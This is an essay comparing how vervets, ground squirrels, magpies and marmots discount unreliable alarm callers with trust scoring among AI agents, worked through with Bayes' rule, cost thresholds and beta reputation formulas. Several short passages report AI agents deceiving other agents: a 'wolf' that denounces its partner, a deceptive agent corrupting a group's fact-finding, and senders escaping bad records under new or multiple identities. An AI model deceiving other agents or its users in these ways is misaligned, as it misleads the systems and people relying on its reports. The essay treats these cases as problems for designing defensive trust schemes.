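# Discounting unreliable alarm callers in animals as a model for trust among AI agents

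## Judging a report by the record of whoever made it

An animal that hears an alarm call and an AI program that reads a message from another program must both act on a report they cannot check at once, from a source whose reliability they have to learn. One answer is discounting, or giving a report less weight because of its source's past errors. Vervet monkeys and some ground squirrels do this with group members that raise false alarms. Marmots look around for themselves when the caller is unreliable, and meerkats respond to every alarm, whoever gives it. Some AI programs now keep records of one another too, and it is an open question whether the discounting that works for monkeys can guide the design of those records.

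Here, the caller is the animal that gives an alarm call, and the sender is the AI program that sends a report. The receiver is the animal or program that gets the call or report and must decide what to do.

### Alarm calls and playback experiments

Many birds and mammals call out when they notice a predator. The best-known example is the vervet, an African monkey with different calls for different predators. *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents* (2026) recounts that vervets hide in bushes when they hear an eagle call and climb trees when they hear a leopard call. The same paper notes that some animals call even when they are alone. Biologists have suggested that calls may also manipulate listeners or help the caller keep up its own effort to escape. A call is useful evidence to the listener as long as it comes more often in danger than in safety, whatever the caller's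 reason for making it.

Much of what biologists know about listeners comes from playback experiments, field tests in which they play recorded calls of known individuals from hidden loudspeakers. Fischer, Noser and Hammerschmidt (2013), in *Bioacoustic Field Research*, trace the method back to 1890, when Richard Garner used a phonograph to play monkeys' calls to other monkeys in zoos in Washington and New York. It became a standard tool after Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney spent 14 months with vervets in Amboseli, Kenya. Their playbacks showed that vervets respond correctly to a call even when no predator is present. They also gave the first direct evidence that the calls of individual primates differ. Without such differences, listeners could not learn to distrust the particular animal that gave a false alarm.

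In a typical trial, the experimenters hide a loudspeaker in tall grass or behind a bush, in a direction from which the caller could plausibly call. They wait until the real caller is out of sight and, as far as they can tell, no predator is near. Then they play the call and film the subject. The playback is itself a false alarm, and animals learn from it. Fischer and colleagues saw responses weaken over repeated trials, sometimes after a single one, and they advise long gaps between trials. In *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness*, Western Australian magpies spent less time on watch by the eighth call in a series if no sign of a predator had accompanied the calls. This learning is a nuisance in most playback studies, but a study of discounting depends on it. The experimenter must then show that the animal has stopped believing one particular caller, rather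 than stopped responding to alarm calls in general or learned that the calls come from a loudspeaker.

### AI agents that report to one another

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that acts towards a goal and exchanges messages with others. Agents that work, bargain or share information with one another form a multi-agent system. Some of these systems are open to the public. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) gives the example of Moltbook, a community built around exchanges between agents, and examines how invented claims spread once someone plants them in messages or web articles.

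AI agents, too, often cannot check what they read. In *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026), a central model has to choose among several other models' answers without seeing the document that would show which is right. It can instead use a record of which models were right on earlier tasks.

In an experiment in *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), five artificial actors received the same scripted falsehood under different trust settings, and the setting determined whether the falsehood entered their working beliefs. When nothing filtered the testimony, all five accepted it in every run, and the three runs produced 884, 992 and 897 acts based on it. The experimenters declared those trust levels in advance. Monkeys and agents that meet strangers have nobody to do that for them, so they must base their trust on what a source has said before and how it turned out.

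### What a call is worth

Two numbers measure a source's reliability, meaning how well its reports track the truth. Its hit rate is the share of real dangers that it reports. Its false-alarm rate is the share of safe occasions on which it reports danger.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns these numbers into advice for the receiver. Let p be the probability of danger before the call, h the caller's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate. After a call, the probability of danger is

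p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

The rule is easier to read in odds, the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety:

odds after the call = odds before the call × h / f

A call multiplies the odds of danger by the ratio of the caller's hit rate to its false-alarm rate. A caller that calls as often in safety as in danger has a ratio of 1, so its calls carry no information about danger.

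Suppose danger is present on 2% of occasions, so the odds of danger are 1 to 49. Caller A reports 90% of dangers and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe occasions. The ratio of these two rates is 90, so a call from A raises the odds to 90 to 49, a probability of about 0.65. Caller B also reports 90% of dangers but raises a false alarm on 30% of safe occasions. Its ratio is only 3, so a call from B raises the odds to 3 to 49, a probability of about 0.058. Over a thousand occasions, A calls about 28 times and B about 312 times, and each is right 18 times.

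A receiver needs both rates, because combining them into one figure can hide a caller's failure to warn. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (Turner, Spike and Magrath, 2023), which models when one species should flee at another's calls, defines reliability as the total probability that the caller classifies the situation correctly. By that measure A scores 0.988 and B 0.704. But an animal that never called would warn nobody and still score 0.98, because danger is rare.

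A caller can have a high false-alarm rate without being deceitful or careless. Turner and colleagues use signal detection theory, in which a caller receives evidence of varying strength and calls when it passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more predators but produces more false alarms. To reduce both misses and false alarms, a caller must get better at telling predators from harmless things. In the standard version of the theory, which assumes normally distributed evidence, B's rates imply that B tells them apart about half as well as A does. B matches A's hit rate by calling on weaker evidence. Under the model, this policy makes sense for callers that are especially harmed by missing a predator. The receiver can discount B's alarms without judging B's honesty.

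### When the caller's identity changes the response

What the receiver should do also depends on how much it would lose by fleeing and by being caught. Suppose fleeing always saves the animal but uses 1 unit of energy and feeding time, whether or not there is a predator, and being caught means a loss of L units. The average loss from staying is then L multiplied by the probability of danger, so fleeing is better when that probability exceeds 1/L. This is the action threshold, the probability above which the animal loses less on average by acting on the report than by ignoring it.

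*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies the rule to an animal that hears a noise a lion might have made. If fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack would lose the animal 10,000, it should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. When the chance is only just above 1%, the animal will run unnecessarily about 99 times in 100, but running still loses it the fewest calories on average.

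The table gives the receiver's losses over a thousand occasions for callers A and B. It leaves out the two predators in twenty that each caller misses, because those losses are the same under either policy.

| Caller and cost of being caught | Flee at every call | Ignore every call |
|---|---|---|
| A, L = 10 | 28 | 180 |
| B, L = 10 | 312 | 180 |
| A, L = 100 | 28 | 1,800 |
| B, L = 100 | 312 | 1,800 |

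With L = 10 the action threshold is 0.1. Only A's calls exceed it, so the receiver should flee for A and ignore B. With L = 100 the threshold drops to 0.01 and both callers' calls exceed it, so a receiver that has learned each caller's record responds just as one with no memory would. At these rates the caller's identity changes the response only while L is between about 1.5 and 17. Below that range the receiver should ignore both callers, and above it the receiver should flee for both. An animal that responds the same way to every alarm may therefore be unable to tell reliable callers from unreliable ones, or it may be able to tell them apart but have no reason to respond differently.

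With L = 100, silence matters too. The 2% chance of danger before any call is already above the 1% threshold, so an animal with nobody on watch should stay under cover. A's silence lowers that chance to about 0.2% and B's to about 0.3%, so the animal can feed while either caller is watching and quiet. The bad caller's silence is nearly as reassuring as the good one's because B misses no more predators than A.

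The rule depends on simplifying assumptions. If fleeing averts only half of the harm, the threshold doubles to 2/L. Each flight may also do the receiver more harm as flights become more frequent, and a receiver that responds to B flees on almost a third of all occasions. When Turner and colleagues add energy reserves to their model, prey that encounter predators very often do better if they ignore more alarms and keep feeding. A receiver may also be able to spend some time or energy checking for danger before it decides whether to flee. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) uses such checks to measure trust among language-model agents. When each check uses up resources, trust is measured by the drop in how often an agent checks a partner that has proved reliable.

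### From a record to a trust score

No receiver knows a caller's rates beforehand. It has at most a memory of past reports and how they turned out. Designers of reputation systems boil such a memory down to a trust score, a number that sums up a source's record and sets how much weight its reports get. A simple and widely useful formula comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, who had online markets such as eBay in mind. After r correct and s false reports, the score is

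(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The derivation initially treats every long-run share of correct reports, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After r correct and s false reports, Bayes' rule gives a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, and the score is its mean. Seven correct reports and one false one give 8/10, or 0.8. Adding 1 to each count has the same effect as starting every source with one correct and one false report. Without this, a source with only one report would score 1 if the report was correct and 0 if it was false.

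A newcomer has r = 0 and s = 0, so it starts at 0.5 because there is no evidence about it yet. Other starting points are possible. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2025) reviews several answers to this "cold start" problem, such as giving a newcomer the average score of others or judging it by agents with similar visible traits.

If a correct report means an alarm that proved true, the score estimates the probability that the receiver has to compare with 1/L. In a long record, A's score would settle near 0.65 and B's near 0.058. The formula also shows that a receiver should be slower to start ignoring a caller when the stakes are higher. The score of a newcomer that gives only false alarms falls to the action threshold after eight of them if L = 10, and after 98 if L = 100.

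One weakness of the shortcut is that the score depends on how common danger is. If caller A moved to a place where predators are ten times rarer, only about 15% of its alarms would be true, even though its eyesight would be as good as before. Scores from different surroundings, or from tasks of different difficulty, are therefore hard to compare.

The other weakness is that a count of alarms leaves out the dangers a source never reported, so a caller that misses most predators can still have an excellent trust score if its few alarms are true. *Multiple adaptive and non-adaptive processes determine responsiveness to heterospecific alarm calls*, a study of African savannah herbivores, avoids this by separating a caller's consistency (how regularly it calls when the receiver's predators are present) from the reliability of a single call. The researchers set up life-sized photographs of predators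 in 649 trials and noted which animals called, so they could also tell which ones failed to call.

Jøsang and Ismail also let old entries fade, so that a source's recent conduct counts for more.

### Where existing trust schemes come from

Although the two problems match closely, searches of the literature found no AI trust scheme that borrows from alarm calling. An obscure one may exist. Designers have borrowed from other parts of biology.

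The closest parallel is CONFIDANT, a protocol for wireless networks in which every device passes on traffic for the others. In *Performance Analysis of the CONFIDANT Protocol* (Buchegger and Le Boudec, 2002), devices send messages labelled ALARM to warn of neighbours that fail to forward traffic. A device acts on an alarm only if it fully trusts the source, or if several partly trusted sources report the same thing and their trust adds up to that of one fully trusted source. In simulation, a network with up to 60% misbehaving devices worked almost as well as one with none.

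Devices in CONFIDANT send alarms, but its biological model is grooming. Buchegger and Le Boudec took the model from Richard Dawkins's account of birds that pick parasites off each other's heads, in which "grudgers" stop helping any bird that failed to return the favour. A monkey that discounts a false alarmer remembers who was wrong, but a device in CONFIDANT loses its good rating for how it handles traffic, not for the accuracy of its earlier alarms.

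Chandrasekharan (2002) started from animal signals, using Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, which holds that a signal is reliable when it is a burden to produce or to fake. The peacock's tail is the usual example. With such signals, listeners need no record of individuals, because the burden makes the signal reliable. Gómez Mármol and Martínez Pérez (2011) used ant colonies as the model for trust between wireless sensors. Lygizou and Kalles took their idea from the way connections between neurons strengthen and weaken. In their scheme, the agent that offers a service stores the record of its own performance, whereas an animal listening for alarms remembers the callers. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) applies human gossip to language-model agents. The listening agent rates a story on a five-point scale, partly by the reputation of whoever tells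 it.

Trust scores for AI agents and the discounting of alarm callers by animals thus seem to have arisen separately. That makes their similarity more interesting, but it also means that nobody has designed the trust scores to fit the conditions under which discounting benefits an animal.

### Four points of comparison

Whether a lesson from one case applies to another depends on how much a mistake harms the receiver, what the sender gains by misleading it, whether the receiver ever learns the truth, and whether the sender can abandon its identity.

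The consequences of error determine how reliable a report must be before an agent should act on it, and therefore when a record of the caller's reliability is worth keeping. For an animal, these consequences depend on predators and terrain. People who build AI agents can change them, for instance by letting an agent undo what it did in response to a false report. A multi-agent system may also handle reports with very different stakes, so that one trust score has to be compared with many thresholds.

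In the formulas above, a caller's rates are fixed, like the bias of a coin. But a sender that profits from deception can behave well until a lie is worth telling, so its past may not predict its future. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned through honest sales and by praising each other. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same tactic in a game of hidden roles, where one "wolf" denounces its partner so that the other players will mistake the accuser for an ally.

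To update r and s, a receiver has to learn whether reports were true. An animal that dives into its burrow may never find out whether a predator was there. Feng and colleagues' system updates its records from correctness labels that a benchmark or the environment provides, and such labels may be scarce outside a test. Agreement among agents is a poor substitute for them. In the experiments in *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), one deceptive agent that held key evidence badly damaged its group's ability to recover the facts, and honest agents could keep passing on the false evidence after the deceiver had left. A receiver that counted each repetition as a separate confirmation would come to trust the wrong sources more.

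A record stays attached to a caller only while the caller keeps the same identity. A monkey cannot easily change its voice, but a program can escape a bad record by returning under a new name, which is called whitewashing. Suppose caller B has given 50 alarms, of which three were true. Its trust score is 4/52, or about 0.08, so a receiver with L = 10 ignores it. Under a new name, B's score returns to 0.5, and B can give eight more false alarms before the receiver ignores it again. One party can also run many names at once, called Sybil identities, and present them as independent witnesses. Starting newcomers below the action threshold removes the reward for changing names, but it also means that honest newcomers are ignored until they have built up a record.

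## Vervet monkeys and ground squirrels that ignore false alarmers

In 1988 Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth, who had run the Amboseli playbacks, tested whether vervets learn to distrust a particular caller. They used two calls that vervets give about rival groups, the wrr and the chutter. *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (Cheney and Seyfarth, 1996) describes the calls and the experiment. A female that meets neighbours encroaching on her group's range often gives a wrr, a loud, long trill. About 45% of encounters between groups go no further than an exchange of wrrs. Others turn into chases and fights, and then females often give a chutter, which sounds different from a wrr.

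### Distrust of one caller on one subject

The experiment used habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. *Signalers and Receivers in Animal Communication* (Seyfarth and Cheney, 2003) describes the general method, which comes from research on human infants. The experimenters first measure an animal's normal response to each of two calls. They then play one call repeatedly until the response has dropped, and then play the second. If the response to the second call is also well below normal, the animal apparently treats the two calls as alike. A normal response means the habituation has not carried over.

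Cheney and Seyfarth repeatedly played one vervet's wrr to a listener with no rival group present. The listener came to ignore the wrrs, and she then responded just as weakly to the same monkey's chutter, a different call. She did not ignore another monkey's chutter. Allen (2013), a philosopher who had helped to plan the study, writes in *Information and uncertainty in meerkats and monkeys* that the repetitions in such an experiment are hard to arrange because suitable moments are spread over days and weeks.

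In a separate test, Cheney and Seyfarth repeatedly played one monkey's leopard alarm, with no leopard nearby, until the listener stopped responding. The listener then responded to the same monkey's eagle alarm as strongly as if an eagle had appeared.

| Call repeated with nothing there | Call played next | Listener's response |
|---|---|---|
| One monkey's wrr | The same monkey's chutter | Weak |
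| One monkey's wrr | Another monkey's chutter | Not reduced |
| One monkey's leopard alarm | The same monkey's eagle alarm | Strong |

The vervets distrusted a particular caller on a particular subject. They ignored her chutters, the calls that warn of rival groups, but still responded to her eagle alarm and to other vervets' chutters.

The test with another monkey's chutter also rules out the possibility that listeners had believed the wrrs and found the chutter redundant. Diana monkeys, which live in West African forests, do seem to ignore redundant sounds. In experiments that Seyfarth and Cheney review, female Diana monkeys heard a male's leopard alarm and answered with alarms. Five minutes later, a leopard's growl from the same place drew no calls from them, but an eagle's shriek did. If the vervets had likewise accepted that rivals were near, a chutter from any monkey would have been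 redundant.

A single trust score for each caller would miss the distinction vervets make between subjects. Suppose a monkey has given 20 true eagle alarms and eight false wrrs. Jøsang and Ismail's formula gives her 21/30, or 0.7, for all her calls together. Separate records would give her about 0.95 for eagle alarms and 0.1 for wrrs, so the combined score is too low for the first and too high for the second. Separate records take longer to build, because each draws on fewer calls. Vervets partly avoid this problem by counting false wrrs against the same caller's chutters too.

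Whether distrust should stay within one subject depends on why the caller was wrong. A monkey that often mistakes harmless animals for leopards may still be good at recognising eagles, so the reliability of its leopard alarms is a poor guide to that of its eagle alarms. A caller that gives false leopard alarms to drive others away from food could use false eagle alarms for the same purpose. The vervets' rule therefore suits honest mistakes better than deceit. Cheney and Seyfarth conclude from other experiments that monkeys do not attribute to others beliefs different from their own, so a vervet probably does not consider whether a caller meant to mislead it.

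The listener may also have responded to the eagle alarm because missing an eagle can be fatal, even if it trusted the caller less on every subject. If fleeing is worthwhile whenever the probability of a real eagle exceeds 0.01, it is still the better choice after that probability drops from 0.9 to 0.3. Ignoring a wrr usually has milder consequences, so a similar loss of trust would change the listener's behavior sooner. The stakes cannot be the whole explanation, because the vervets did stop responding to the false leopard alarms. But some distrust may have spread from leopards to eagles without changing what the listener did. Testing two calls about unrelated minor matters would make such a spread easier to detect.

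Experimenters also need to know how strongly vervets respond before any false alarms. Ducheminsky (2013), *Alarm calls of vervet monkeys*, played recorded alarm calls to vervets. Twenty-two responded appropriately, 18 responded inappropriately and 114, about three in four, showed no predator avoidance. With so many vervets ignoring the playbacks, a weak response to a single one is no evidence of distrust. The habituation method avoids this problem by comparing the response with the normal response to the same type of call. Other species may not behave like vervets, and an attempt to repeat the experiment with meerkats found no transfer between calls.

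### Ground squirrels and the stuffed badger

The vervets heard false alarms from one caller but had no truthful caller for comparison. Hare and Atkins (2001), in *The squirrel that cried wolf*, included one in their experiment with juvenile Richardson's ground squirrels, burrowing rodents of the North American prairies. They played one squirrel's alarm calls in the presence of a stuffed badger and another squirrel's calls with no predator in sight. By the tenth false alarm, the juveniles were spending less time on watch in response to the unreliable caller. Their vigilance after the reliable caller's alarms did not decline, according to *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness to alarm* (Silvestri, Morgan and Ridley, 2019), which used a similar design with magpies. Yellow-bellied marmots do the opposite and look around for longer in response to unreliable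 callers.

A juvenile squirrel that has just left its burrow has little experience of any caller. It could use a caller's age or kinship to guess how reliable the caller is, much as some trust schemes judge a newcomer by agents with similar traits. Adult vervets seem to check the sky instead of relying on a caller's age, though age would be a sensible guide because infants often give eagle alarms at pigeons. Seyfarth and Cheney report that nearby adults usually look up at these alarms but rarely join in. When an infant is the first to spot a real eagle, adults often repeat the alarm, about as often as they would for an adult caller.

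Hare and his colleagues found no sign that ground squirrels use age or kinship in this way. The squirrels' responses did not differ with the caller's age, and juveniles responded no differently to their own mother's alarm calls. Squirrels may not need such first guesses if young and old callers are about equally reliable, or if missing a predator is so dangerous that they should always respond to a newcomer's alarm. The discounting that Hare and Atkins observed came from experience with particular callers.

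Adult ground squirrels were more vigilant when two squirrels gave the alarm than when one did. Bayes' rule shows why this can make sense even if both callers are unreliable. Each call from caller B in the previous section multiplied the odds of danger by 3. If two such callers make their mistakes independently, their calls together multiply the odds by 9. If danger is present on 2% of occasions, its probability is 0.058 after one call and about 0.16 after both. A listener with an action threshold of 0.1 should therefore ignore either caller alone and flee when both call.

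The calculation fails if the callers make the same mistakes. Both may have taken the same harmless bird for a hawk, or one may have called because it heard the other. AI agents built on the same model may similarly repeat one another's errors. If the second squirrel calls every time the first does, its alarm adds no information. The squirrels' extra vigilance does not show whether they account for shared mistakes. They may not be weighing reports at all, and may just habituate more slowly to two callers than to one.

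### Magpies and the rubber snake

Silvestri and colleagues tested whether listeners still respond differently to reliable and unreliable callers once the predator is gone. They worked with eight groups of Western Australian magpies. In each group they recorded the alarm calls of two adults of the same sex and rank and of similar age, and picked a third adult as the listener. They played one caller's alarm eight times, once every 30 seconds. With each call they revealed a rubber snake within five metres of the listener and tugged it with fishing line to imitate a snake moving through grass. They played the other caller's alarm on the same schedule but kept the snake hidden. They ran the two series in random order, at least 20 minutes apart.

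After the first call, the listeners spent 71.6% of the next 30 seconds on watch if the snake was there and 59.4% if it was not, a difference too small to suggest that they trusted either caller more at the start. After the eighth call, the figures were 56.1% and 9.1%. The magpies had spent about 12% of their time on watch before the playbacks began, so the eighth call without a snake had almost no effect.

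Those figures alone do not show that the magpies had learned anything about the callers, because a bird that can see a snake has good reason to stay alert whoever is calling. Ten minutes after both series had ended, Silvestri and colleagues therefore played one more call from each caller, this time without a snake. The magpies spent more time on watch after the call from the caller previously paired with the snake. The difference was clear over the first half-minute and remained over the full minute. They did not completely ignore the other caller, which makes sense if missing a real snake would be much worse than looking up for nothing.

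The experiment was small, with one listener in each of eight groups, and used only one recording of each caller. A magpie could have learned that a particular sound came with a snake without recognising whose voice it was, so Silvestri and colleagues leave open whether magpies tell individual callers apart. An experimenter could settle this by training the birds on one recording of each caller and testing them on another from the same caller.

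The experiment also had no third caller with a neutral record, so the final test cannot distinguish a loss of trust in the caller that had no snake from a gain in trust in the caller that did. This matters to anyone copying the animals' method, because a system that promotes accurate sources treats newcomers differently from one that demotes inaccurate ones.

The speed of the change is also puzzling, because the listeners lived in the same groups as the callers and must have heard many of their earlier alarms. Suppose a listener remembers 40 true alarms and ten false ones from a group member, which gives a trust score of 41/52, or about 0.79. Eight more false alarms lower it only to 41/60, or about 0.68, yet the magpies' response collapsed within four minutes. Perhaps they give recent calls far more weight, as in the fading records that Jøsang and Ismail proposed. They may also have treated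 the eight calls as one long false alarm about a snake. In that case they learned to ignore only that alarm and may have trusted the same caller again the next day, which a test after ten minutes could not show.

### Habituation or a judgement of reliability

None of these animals needs an idea of reliability to respond less to a caller that has been wrong, since they might simply get used to its voice. But simple habituation depends on repetition, and the magpies heard both callers equally often; the callers differed in whether a snake appeared.

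Seyfarth and Cheney describe this kind of learning in terms of conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another. They draw on the psychologist Robert Rescorla, who argued that a signal is informative when the event it predicts is more likely after the signal than without it. By that standard, a caller's alarms are uninformative if it is as likely to call when there is no danger as when there is. An animal that learns how well each caller's alarms predict danger is therefore tracking reliability, even if it has no concept of reliability.

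The vervet results are harder to explain by habituation to a voice, because the listener ignored the caller on one subject and heeded her on another. The listener also changed what she expected from the caller's chutters because of what she had learned about the caller's wrrs. Allen argues that the monkeys must have some mental structure that links the two calls. The link cannot come from the sounds, which differ, or from a change in how the caller used chutters, which remained as good a guide to rival groups as before because the experimenters had falsified only her wrrs.

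Habituation did not pass between leopard and eagle alarms, even though both occur when a predator is near. Allen uses this to answer the objection that the two calls about neighbours are linked simply because both occur when another group is near. A critic could add that different predators tend to turn up in different places. Allen replies that the monkeys would still have to learn which differences in setting matter for alarms and which to disregard for calls about neighbours, and this learned grouping is the structure he has in mind. His argument shows that vervets sort calls into groups, but not what the groups consist of.

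The psychologist Roger Thompson proposed that animals treat two things as equivalent when they have learned to respond to both in the same way. Vervets escape differently after leopard and eagle alarms, so they would treat those two calls as different. Wrrs and chutters both prepare listeners to face other vervets, so they would be treated as equivalent. If vervets also learn separately for each caller's voice, this would produce all three results in the table without vervets understanding what the calls mean.

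Cheney and Seyfarth (1997), in *Why Animals Don't Have Language*, object that vervets have no single response to wrrs and chutters, their calls about rival groups. The same call can lead to indifference on one occasion and a chase on another. Vervets also give these calls to a single male that has just joined their group, and gradually switch to other calls as he settles in. Cheney and Seyfarth infer that the calls stand for a type of event. The variety of responses is evidence against a simple reflex, but wrrs and chutters could still share more responses with each other than leopard and eagle alarms do, and that overlap might be enough for Thompson's account. Seyfarth and Cheney acknowledged in 2003 that no experiment clearly separated the two explanations for Diana monkeys' calls.

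Michael Owren and Drew Rendall question the idea that calls carry information. In their view, calls evolved to influence listeners by acting on their nervous systems. Alarm calls are loud, abrupt and noisy, so they are good at getting attention and causing arousal. Owren and Rendall think that describing calls in terms of information brings in assumptions from human language that don't fit other animals.

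Seyfarth and Cheney accept that the sound of a call matters but doubt that sound alone can explain how listeners respond. At an eagle alarm, vervets on the ground look up or run into a bush, vervets in a tree may come down, and those already in a bush usually do nothing. The simpler explanation is that all of them have learned from the call that an eagle is near, rather than that the same call arouses each of them differently. In baboons, the caller's identity matters. After a fight, Seyfarth and Cheney played the loser a grunt, which baboons often give in friendly encounters. If the grunt came from her opponent, the loser became more willing to approach that opponent and to let her come near. A grunt from a dominant female that had not been in the fight had no such effect.

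Accounts that rely on sound alone have trouble explaining the discounting experiments, because a monkey's chutter drew a weaker response than usual after the same monkey's false wrrs. The listener's experience of the caller had changed, but the sound had not. Owren and Rendall can explain this by adding that animals learn emotional responses to individual voices, which they accept does happen. Their account then predicts much the same behaviour as the informational one. Allen regards the choice between information and influence as a false one, since a call can hardly inform a receiver without influencing it.

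It is easier to test whether an animal has merely habituated than to test what the calls mean to it. A habituated response often returns after a sudden, unrelated disturbance such as a loud noise. Distrust of a caller should persist after the noise, because the noise is not evidence about whether the caller's alarms are true. Distrust should fade if that caller gives an alarm and a predator then appears, and fade less if the true alarm comes from another caller.

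## Marmots that check for themselves when the caller is unreliable

Yellow-bellied marmots are cat-sized relatives of ground squirrels and live in family groups in the mountains of western North America. They seem to stop eating and look around for longer when a caller has given false alarms, whereas vervets and Richardson's ground squirrels respond less to such a caller. The evidence comes from three experiments in *Reliability and the adaptive utility of discrimination among alarm callers* (Blumstein, Verneyre and Daniel, 2004).

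### A badger in view and a badger under a tarp

In one experiment, each marmot heard ten minutes of rapid calling from one individual while a stuffed badger stood in view, and ten minutes of another individual's calls while a tarp covered the badger. Badgers eat marmots, so the caller paired with the visible badger seemed reliable and the other did not. Before and after this training, the experimenters played both individuals' calls and measured how long the marmot spent eating a handful of bait. Blumstein (2007), in *The Evolution, Function, and Meaning of Marmot Alarm Communication*, stresses that such tests need recordings not used in training. Otherwise an animal may just remember one sound, as the magpies tested by Silvestri and colleagues may have done.

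The marmots ate less and looked around more after the unreliable caller's calls than after the reliable caller's, the opposite of what the experimenters expected. The statistical support is weak. If the callers' reliability made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 6.6% of the time (p = 0.066). The usual limit is 5%, but the experimenters had set theirs at 10% beforehand because the experiment could disturb the animals and they kept the sample small for ethical reasons. Setting the limit in advance stopped them from changing it to suit the result, but when there is no real effect, a 10% limit accepts twice as many chance findings as a 5% limit.

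The marmots may also have learned something other than reliability. The stuffed badger never attacked, so after ten minutes a marmot might have decided that the badger was harmless and that alarms about it could be ignored. It would have had no such reason to ignore the calls beside the tarp, which did not reveal what the caller had seen. Hare and Atkins's ground squirrels stayed vigilant after alarms paired with a stuffed badger, which counts against this explanation, but they were juveniles of another species.

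In another experiment, marmots ate less after hearing calls degraded as if they had travelled a long way than after clear calls that seemed to come from nearby. If marmots judged only how close the danger was, they should have eaten more after the degraded calls. Blumstein treats a degraded call as less reliable information, so he counts this result as support for the badger experiment. Another possible explanation is that marmots need longer to work out where a degraded call came from.

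In the remaining experiment, the marmots responded more when more than one marmot called. Blumstein and Daniel (2004), in *Yellow-bellied marmots discriminate between the alarm calls of individuals*, give a likely reason: a predator is much more likely to be present when two or more marmots call. But the marmots looked around more both when extra callers made danger more certain and when an unreliable caller left it in doubt, which makes it harder to say what drives their vigilance. An explanation in which both certainty and doubt can raise vigilance could fit almost any result unless it specifies when vigilance should fall.

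### How many callers a marmot can tell apart

Blumstein and Daniel had already shown that marmots can tell callers apart. They played whistles from six adult females to 19 marmots from other groups. Each marmot heard one female's whistles every ten seconds for two minutes, and by the end was eating as much as before. It then heard five new whistles, either from the same female or from another. The marmots ate less in the first ten seconds if the female was different (p = 0.016), but the difference over the full minute was not statistically significant.

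This experiment is hard to reconcile with the one using the badger. The marmots in this experiment lost interest in a caller after two minutes of false alarms, but in the badger experiment, ten minutes of false alarms beside a tarp seemed to make them warier. The speed of the calls may explain the difference. Yellow-bellied marmots call faster when the risk is greater, so a long burst of rapid calls with no visible threat may be especially unsettling. Repeating the tarp training with slow calls could test this.

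Marmots also ate less while hearing juveniles' calls than while hearing adult females' calls. Blumstein and Daniel had expected the opposite, because young marmots seem to call at more things that are harmless to adults. The result could mean that marmots investigate more when a caller is unreliable, but it fits equally well with Blumstein and Daniel's preferred explanation, that marmots watch for danger to vulnerable young relatives.

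To keep a separate record for each caller, a marmot needs enough differences between voices. Blumstein and Munos (2005), in *Individual, age and sex-specific information is contained in yellow-bellied marmot alarm calls*, estimated how many callers the sounds could distinguish. They recorded 124 marmots, took 43 measurements of each call and combined these into six uncorrelated measures. For each measure they used a formula devised by Michael Beecher:

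information in bits = log₂ √((F + n − 1) / n)

F compares the variation between animals with the variation among each animal's calls. n is the number of calls per animal, and the square root estimates how widely calls vary across the population relative to the calls of a single animal. A ratio of 2 gives one bit, enough to sort callers into two groups. The six measures together gave at least 3.37 bits, which Blumstein later rounded to 3.4. Since 2 to the power of 3.37 is 10.3, the calls carry enough information to tell about ten marmots apart.

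That roughly matches the number of permanent residents in a group. A group typically has one adult female, though females do best in groups of three, and there may be up to eight yearlings. Swallows that nest in colonies need more distinctive calls because parents have to find their own chicks among many others. Cliff and bank swallow calls carry 8.7 and 10.2 bits, compared with 4.6 and 3.8 for barn and rough-winged swallows, which do not nest in colonies.

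The match with group size may be partly a coincidence. It leaves out the pups, and a breeding female weans about four a year. The estimate may also be too low, because Blumstein and Munos define n as the 124 animals rather than the number of calls per animal, and a larger n gives fewer bits. When they gave a statistical classifier all 43 measurements for the 59 marmots recorded more than once, it assigned 94.3% of calls to the right caller, and telling 59 animals apart takes nearly six bits. The 94.3% is too high if the classifier was tested on the calls it had learned from. A classifier's accuracy also does not show how many voices a marmot can remember.

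The differences between callers are still detectable at a typical listener's distance. Blumstein and Munos played calls through marmot habitat and recorded them again 40 metres away, which is often the distance between group members. The classifier still identified callers far better than chance. It is less clear how listeners use the ability to tell callers apart, and Pollard (2011) explores this question with a model in *Making the most of alarm signals*.

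### Fleeing, ignoring or checking

Blumstein explains the badger result as a response to uncertainty. A listener can't judge from an unreliable caller's alarm how great the danger is, so it has to find out for itself. After a reliable caller's alarm, a brief look may be enough for the listener to see that the caller made a mistake.

The example of callers A and B can show when checking makes sense. As before, fleeing costs 1 and being caught costs L = 10. Suppose a check costs 0.2. If it reveals a predator, the marmot flees at a cost of 1, but because it has lost time it still suffers a tenth of L on average, which is another 1. With p as the probability of danger after the call, the expected cost of checking is

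0.2 + p × (1 + 1)

| Situation | Probability of danger | Flee | Ignore | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calls | 0.65 | 1 | 6.47 | 1.49 |
| B calls | 0.058 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Nobody on watch | 0.02 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The marmot should flee when A calls and check when B calls. B's alarm is still useful because, with nobody on watch, the marmot should keep eating rather than check. With these losses, checking is the best choice whenever the probability of danger is between 2.5% and 40%. If a caller reported 90% of dangers, its alarms would be worth checking even if it also called on 70% of safe occasions.

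The single action threshold thus becomes two, one for checking and one for fleeing without checking. The second threshold also sets a limit on vigilance, which the account lacked. If two independent callers as unreliable as B give the alarm, the marmot should still check. With four, the probability of danger would be about 0.62, and the marmot should flee at once.

The option to check also makes the caller's identity matter at higher stakes. The receiver should flee when A calls and check when B calls until L reaches about 129. When it could only flee or ignore the call, the caller's identity stopped mattering once L reached about 17.

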